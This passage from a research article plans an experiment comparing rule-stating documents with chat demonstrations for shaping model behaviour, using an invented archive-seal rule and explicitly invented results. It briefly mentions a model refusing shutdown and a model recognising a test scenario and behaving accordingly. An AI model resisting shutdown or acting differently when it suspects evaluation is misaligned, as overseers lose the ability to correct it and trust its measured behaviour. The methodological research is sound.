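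*Under the Influence* (Sindlinger, Güven and colleagues, 2026) gives reason to be careful with all such rankings. Sindlinger, Güven and colleagues trained small GPT-2 models with and without the text that expressed certain facts or grammatical patterns, so they knew which text should matter. Influence functions tended to rank that text higher. For facts in Wikipedia, however, only 19% of the top ten sentences mentioned both relevant names, such as Paris and France, and 66% mentioned just one. A document can therefore rank high when it is related to an output but doesn't contain the information behind it. The Hal scene may have contributed to the refusal to shut down, but its rank alone doesn't prove it.

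Such rankings still contain some causal information. In *Where's the Indirect Evidence?* (2026), a study of grammar, removing highly ranked sentences that did not directly show the pattern reduced accuracy more than removing the same number of random ones.

### Wide effects and small changes

If finetuning adds a constant direction to the model's activations, its effects should generalise most widely, because the direction is present whatever the prompt. The direction should also have unwanted effects, such as putting cake recipes in a joke about physics. But a constant direction needn't have a reliable effect. In *Understanding Unreliability of Steering Vectors in Language Models*, Braun (2025) studied 36 behaviours in a 7-billion-parameter Llama 2 model and found that steering worked best when the examples used to compute the vector changed the model's activations in similar directions.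 Earlier work that Braun reviews found that steering can have the opposite of the intended effect on some inputs and often transfers poorly when the prompt changes. Braun's vectors came from pairs of contrasting examples, so vectors that arise in finetuning might behave differently.

Silent recall could carry a principle into very different situations if something in the prompt triggers it. A small change in wording could then make the behaviour disappear even though the task is the same. Meinke and Evans found a weaker effect when they asked about capital cities instead of countries, which fits this prediction. Inference during training should be less sensitive to wording, but the behaviour would be missing wherever the model had not inferred the relevant consequence during training.

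If documents work by changing the model's expectations, good conduct should carry over to unfamiliar tasks as long as the model is playing the same character, though giving the character a new name could undo this. If documents work by making a topic more salient, they should also affect many tasks, but a developer could not count on the direction of the effects. Those effects should shrink when the prompt raises the topic, because the topic would then also be salient for the model trained without the documents.

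## A complete test, step by step

None of the experiments so far compared statements with demonstrations in matched amounts, at several distances, and again after later training. A researcher could combine their better features in one design. The example here, an archive with numbered seals, is invented, and so are its results.

### The question and the rule

The researcher first decides which of the four questions to answer: whether statements have any effect, whether they prevail when they conflict with examples, whether they give a higher far score for the same budget, or whether their score falls less with distance. Suppose the researcher chooses the third. The researcher should record this choice before training anything, because an experiment with several models and tests will often contain at least one comparison that favours statements.

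The rule should be one no model could have encountered in pretraining. In the example, the Ostrel Archive puts a numbered seal on every record. When two records disagree, the archive's AI assistants use the one with the lower seal number. If the record with seal 418 lists a field as 12 hectares and the record with seal 733 lists it as 15, the assistant answers 12. Every test case has two values, so a short program can score the answers, and a model that ignores the seals should be right about half the time.

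In practice it may not be, because low numbers often mark the first or best of something, and a model may also prefer newer records. Baines and colleagues advise checking for such preferences early. In Dispatch, they set the price ranges so the control model chose about evenly between the two rules. In the archive, the researcher can vary which record comes first, which is newer and which gives the larger value, so none of these predicts the seal number. Half the training runs should use the reversed rule, in which the higher seal wins, so any existing preference for low numbers cancels out.

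Baines and colleagues also recommend a small pilot, in which the researcher trains a finished assistant on the documents to see whether it can learn the rule at all. They skipped this step at first and wasted staff time and computing.

### Writing the two datasets

The documents state the rule but never show anyone applying it to a pair of records. They can be handbooks, job advertisements, news articles or letters of complaint. Because of the reversal curse, at least half of the sentences stating the rule should mention the disagreement before the action. They should also state the rule positively, since models handle negation badly. Baines and colleagues likewise did not write charter documents that named the coin rule and denied it.

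Such documents can easily include demonstrations by accident. "Faced with seals 418 and 733, the clerk used 418" is a demonstration, even in a handbook. Baines and colleagues sorted their documents by the instruction they had given the writing model, which let at least one demonstration through. Screening the text itself is safer. A program can flag any document that contains two seal numbers, and a language model can flag cases described in words. The researcher then reads a random sample. If 300 documents contain no demonstration, the 95% upper limit on the true rate is about 3/300, or 1%, which would still allow 20 of 2,000 documents to contain one.

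In each demonstration, a user supplies two conflicting records and the assistant answers with the value from the record with the lower seal. Baines and colleagues made their demonstrations from 100 templates, in styles from memos to telegrams, and used a program to fill in the details. They held back ten templates for testing. Using a program also makes it easy to check for shortcuts, such as the lower seal always being on the shorter record.

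Explained demonstrations add a reason: surveyors who measured the land themselves received the low seals, and copyists received the high ones. The documents omit this reason so that they contain only the rule in the plain demonstrations. A researcher interested in reasons would also need documents that include it.

### Seven versions of the model

Each version of the model, or arm of the experiment, is trained first on documents and then on chats:

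| Arm | Documents | Chats |
|---|---|---|
| Neutral | Neutral | Neutral |
| Statements | State the rule | Neutral |
| Demonstrations | Neutral | Assistant uses the lower seal |
| Explained demonstrations | Neutral | Assistant uses the lower seal and says why |
| Statements plus demonstrations | State the rule | Assistant uses the lower seal |
| Reversed demonstrations | Neutral | Assistant uses the higher seal |
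| Statements against demonstrations | State the rule | Assistant uses the higher seal |

The neutral documents describe the archive and its seals, but not how to choose between records. In the neutral chats, the two records agree, so the answer gives no information about the rule. All seven arms therefore include training on documents about the archive and on chats that answer questions about its records. The reversed demonstrations provide a baseline for measuring how much the opposing statements change the results in the last arm.

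This design still puts statements in documents and demonstrations in chats. Adding one arm with the statements rewritten as chats and another with the demonstrations reprinted in documents would show how much of any difference comes from format. The chats also come last in every arm, which may favour demonstrations when they conflict with statements. Training one extra copy of the model in the opposite order would test this.

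### Tokens, updates and information

A fair comparison would match the number of tokens the model learns to predict, the number of updates to its parameters, and the amount of information about the rule. Usually only two of these can be equal.

Suppose there are 2,000 documents and 2,000 demonstrations, each 500 tokens long, and the model's parameters are updated after every 20 texts. Each dataset then gives 100 updates. But developers usually train only on the assistant's replies, which made up about 2% of each demonstration in Dispatch. At that rate, the model trains on a million tokens from the documents but only 20,000 from the demonstrations. The animal-compassion study had a similar imbalance.

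Matching the number of trained tokens would take 100,000 demonstrations and raise the number of updates from 100 to 5,000. The researcher could keep it at 100 by using 1,000 demonstrations per update, but the model would still see 50 times as many demonstrations as documents.

A simpler solution is to train on every token of the chats, including the user's messages, so that both datasets provide a million trained tokens and 100 updates. The datasets still differ in how much information they give about the rule, because most of the tokens in a demonstration concern fields and dates. One sentence can state the whole rule, whereas a demonstration only shows which of two records the assistant used, which is at most one bit. A learner would therefore need at least ten demonstrations to single out one rule from 1,024 equally likely candidates. Further demonstrations add little about the rule but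 still give practice in applying it, which the documents don't provide, and no single unit measures both information about the rule and practice.

The researcher should therefore match tokens and updates, then repeat the comparison with 250, 500 and 1,000 texts. If statements lead on the far test at every size, the mismatch in information is less likely to explain the lead. The extra runs also let the researcher compare the two kinds of training at equal scores on the near test.

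The combined arm contains twice as much text about the rule as either kind of training alone. To compare the arms with the same amount of text about the rule, the combined arm should have 1,000 documents and 1,000 demonstrations, with neutral text making up the rest.

### Recall and three distances

Before testing behaviour, the researcher checks whether each model trained on the statements can recall the rule. Baines and colleagues wrote 14 differently worded multiple-choice questions for each clause of their charter. They also recommend choosing some very easy behavioural test cases in advance, similar to unit tests in programming.

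A further check is to put the rule in the neutral model's prompt and measure how often the model follows it in far cases. If it does so 70% of the time and guessing would score 50%, a trained model that scores 60% is halfway between guessing and the neutral model's score when told the rule.

The researcher then fixes three behavioural tests, before seeing any results:

- Near: a user asks for the area of a field, in a template that the training data did not use.
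- Middle: a user wants a letter to a cousin that mentions a grandmother's year of birth, and two sealed parish records disagree about the year.
- Far: the model works as an agent in a hospital. It opens two files that give different weights for a patient, with the seals among many other details in the headers, and submits an order for a medicine whose dose depends on the weight.

Google DeepMind listed how each of its far tests differed from its training chats, for example in the number of turns or the use of tools. The researcher should make two such lists, one of how each test differs from the documents and one of how it differs from the demonstrations, because the near test resembles the demonstrations much more closely than the documents.

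### Later training and a few bad examples

Next, the researcher trains every arm further on ordinary chats unrelated to the archive and repeats the three tests. The neutral arm needs this training too, because another arm's lead over it can shrink when the neutral arm improves.

In a separate set of runs, 40 of the 2,000 chats (2%, as in Dispatch) show the assistant breaking the rule. The other 1,960 show it following the rule in the demonstrations arm but are neutral in the statements arm, where only the documents counteract the bad examples. Comparing the two arms shows whether the documents are as effective as the 1,960 good demonstrations at keeping the model following the rule.

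### Comparing the scores

Let *S* be the percentage of cases in which a model follows the rule. In runs with the reversed rule, following it means using the higher seal, so the scoring adjusts for direction as Meinke and Evans did. The difference between statements and demonstrations at distance *d* is

$$\Delta_d = S_{\text{statements},\,d} - S_{\text{demonstrations},\,d}$$

and the interaction, which measures how much that difference changes with distance, is

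$$\Delta_{\text{far}} - \Delta_{\text{near}}$$

These are invented results:

| Arm | Near | Middle | Far |
|---|---|---|---|
| Neutral | 50% | 50% | 50% |
| Statements | 66% | 62% | 60% |
| Demonstrations | 94% | 70% | 50% |
| Explained demonstrations | 93% | 78% | 58% |
| Statements plus demonstrations | 95% | 80% | 66% |
| Reversed demonstrations | 6% | 30% | 50% |
| Statements against demonstrations | 8% | 35% | 55% |

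Statements trail demonstrations by 28 points on the near test and 8 on the middle test, but lead by 10 on the far test, so the interaction between the near and far tests is 38 points. Because the lead changes, the interaction has the same sign in log-odds as in percentage points and can't come from the choice of scale. If statements had trailed on all three tests by a shrinking margin, the choice of scale could have produced the interaction.

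On the main question, the +10 result favours statements, although explained demonstrations come within 2 points of them. In the conflict arm, the statements raise the far score from 50% to 55%, half the gain they produce when unopposed. The calculation from the cheese experiment also works for the combined arm. On the far test, it gives 66 − 60 − 50 + 50 = 6, so the combined effect is 6 points larger than the sum of the two separate effects.

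### The number of trials

How many test cases does it take to detect a difference between 50% and 60%? Miller (2024), in *Adding Error Bars to Evals*, gives a general formula. For independent answers that are either right or wrong, it becomes

$$n = \frac{(z_{\alpha/2}+z_{\beta})^2\,\left[p_1(1-p_1)+p_2(1-p_2)\right]}{(p_1-p_2)^2}$$

Here *p*₁ and *p*₂ are the two true rates. For a test at the 5% level, *z*_{α/2} is 1.96, and for an 80% chance of detecting the difference (the power), *z*_β is 0.84. The square of their sum is about 7.85, so

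$$n = \frac{7.85 \times (0.25 + 0.24)}{0.10^2} \approx 385$$

trials per arm. Halving the difference roughly quadruples the number, to about 1,560 for 50% against 55%. An interaction of 10 points takes about 785 trials per arm at each distance when all the rates are near 50%, since it combines the uncertainty of four scores instead of two.

If all the arms answer the same questions, the researcher can compare them question by question. In one of Miller's examples, this reduces the variance by a third.

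Testing many differences, by contrast, increases the number of trials needed. Comparing six arms with the neutral one at three distances makes 18 tests, and at the 5% level about one would look significant by chance even if no training had any effect. The software library *evalci* (Chandrahas, 2026) includes Holm's correction, which requires stronger evidence as the number of tests grows. The researcher would need about 720 trials per arm to pass its strictest threshold with the same power. If the researcher names a single main comparison in advance, that comparison doesn't need the extra trials.

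### Answers that are not independent

The figure of 385 assumes that each answer is a separate piece of evidence. Ten answers to one prompt are not, because they share its wording and its difficulty. *GYROval* (2026), a paper on measuring cultural values in language models, gives the standard adjustment, called the design effect:

$$N_{\text{effective}} = \frac{N}{1+\rho(m-1)}$$

*N* is the total number of answers, *m* is the number per prompt and ρ is the correlation between answers to the same prompt. Suppose the far test has 40 scenarios, each model answers each scenario ten times, and ρ is 0.3. Each model's 400 answers then give as much information as about 108 independent ones. Even unlimited repeats would give only as much as 133, so a researcher who needs more than that has to write more scenarios.

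The animal-compassion test had 26 questions, which each model answered 30 times. If ρ were 0.5, those 780 answers would give as much information as about 50 independent answers. *Alignment midtraining for animals* reports a standard error of roughly 0.3 percentage points for its standard model. Such a small error presumably reflects only the variation between repeats, not the choice of questions.

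Variation between training runs causes a similar problem, which more test questions can't solve. A training seed is a number that fixes random choices such as the order of the examples, and two runs with different seeds produce different models from the same data. In *BERTs of a feather do not generalize together*, McCoy, Min and Linzen (2019) finetuned BERT, an early language model, 100 times on one dataset. The models scored between 83.6% and 84.8% on questions like those in training. On one far test, which asked whether "the doctor visited the lawyer" implies "the lawyer visited the doctor", they scored between 0% and 66.2%.

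More recent models also vary between training runs. Ginjala, Fosler-Lussier and Parthasarathy (2026), in *Fairness Beyond a Single Run*, trained a speech recognition model with six seeds. The models' word error rates differed by 0.04 percentage points on familiar recordings and by 8.57 on recordings from another source. Making one test set nearly four times larger cut the uncertainty for each model by a factor of nine but barely changed the variation between seeds. In *Thinking in a Low-Resource Language* (2026), three finetuning runs of a 35-billion-parameter model had a spread of 7.7 points, which was larger than the effect of any change the study made to the data or training method.

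If the runs follow a normal distribution, a spread of 7.7 points across three suggests a standard deviation of about 4.5. Suppose it is 5 points for the archive's far test. With *R* runs per arm and *N* independent answers in total, the effective number is

$$N_{\text{effective}} = \frac{p(1-p)}{\tau^2/R + p(1-p)/N}$$

where τ is the standard deviation between runs and *p* is the true rate. For a rate of 50%:

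| Training runs per arm | Independent answers per run | Effective number |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 385 | 79 |
| 1 | Unlimited | 100 |
| 3 | 385 | 238 |
| 5 | 385 | 397 |
| 6 | 385 | 476 |

A single run cannot reach 385, however long the test is. Five runs reach it in theory, but the researcher must also estimate the variation from those few runs. *GYROval* warns that standard methods for grouped data are too optimistic when there are few groups. With 11 to 20 groups, a test at a nominal 5% level gives false positives 8% to 12% of the time. It is safer to treat each run's average score as one data point and use a *t*-test. Six runs per arm then give close to 80% power, and they divide evenly between the rule and its reverse.

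Seven arms with six runs each make 42 training runs, before any later training or conflicting examples. A team that can't afford this could run the neutral, statements and demonstrations arms six times and the others once, and present the single runs as exploratory. Baines and colleagues saved money in one experiment by repeating only the finetuning, starting from the same midtrained models. Doing that here would miss any variation from the document stage, which matters because the statements are in the documents.

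### Results that mislead

Even with enough runs, a score can measure something other than the rule. These are the most likely ways for that to happen in the archive experiment:

| Apparent result | What may have happened | Sign that reveals it |
|---|---|---|
| The model declines to act on a doubtful record | Training damaged its ability to open files or submit orders | It also fails when the records agree, or many of its answers are unreadable |
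| The model follows the rule in the hospital | It recognised the scenario as a test of the rule | Its lead is limited to cases in which it mentions a test, or disappears in a more realistic version |
| Statements carry over to the far test | The test shares names or phrases with the documents | The score falls when the researcher rewords the test but keeps the task |
| The model uses the rule everywhere | One phrase or plot appears so often in the training data that the model repeats it regardless | The archive comes up in answers about cooking |
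| Statements beat demonstrations by 10 points | The difference comes from a single seed | A second run of the same arm differs from the first by a similar amount |

Dispatch shows how unreadable answers can distort a result. After ambiguous finetuning, the GLM-4.5-Air model with coin documents chose the cheapest crew in 92% of cases. When 2% of the demonstrations explicitly favoured the cheapest crew, which should have strengthened the habit, the figure was only 62%. But almost all of the other 38% of responses were unreadable, not clear choices of a different crew. Baines and colleagues could see this because they counted four outcomes separately: the charter's crew, the cheapest crew, some other crew, and an unreadable response.

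Damage can also be less obvious. Arcadia Alignment's *Your Model Organisms Might Be Fried* (2026) tested models that researchers had deliberately trained to have some flaw or unusual character. It measured their general knowledge, how well they followed instructions, how often they refused harmless requests, how consistent their preferences were, and how well they predicted ordinary web text. Most of the models kept their general knowledge, but many followed instructions less well and had less consistent preferences. In one model, the share of responses with properly formed reasoning fell from 100% to 56%.

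Critics replied that some of this was to be expected, since a model trained to be poetic will follow precise instructions less well, and that predicting web text is a poor test of a chat assistant. The model with broken reasoning had been trained in a format with no place for reasoning, according to one of its creators. These objections are reasonable but apply mainly to comparisons with the original model. In the archive experiment, the researcher can run the same checks on the neutral arm, which has had the same amount and format of training. A drop in both arms comes from the procedure, but the comparison could be distorted if only one arm drops.

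Arcadia Alignment also found that content from synthetic documents appeared in unrelated answers. Models trained on articles about a fictional AI system mentioned the system or its fictional developer in 15.2% of 18,584 responses, although no system prompt had introduced either name. In a sample of 300 responses with such a mention, 41% were to prompts unrelated to AI or technology.

Catching such repetition takes fewer resources before training than after. Google DeepMind uses a language model to list the recurring patterns in several batches of the data, merges those that appear in more than one batch, and counts each pattern in a larger sample. The researcher should do this for both the documents and the demonstrations, because removing a stock phrase from only one set would give that set an advantage unrelated to the difference between statements and demonstrations.
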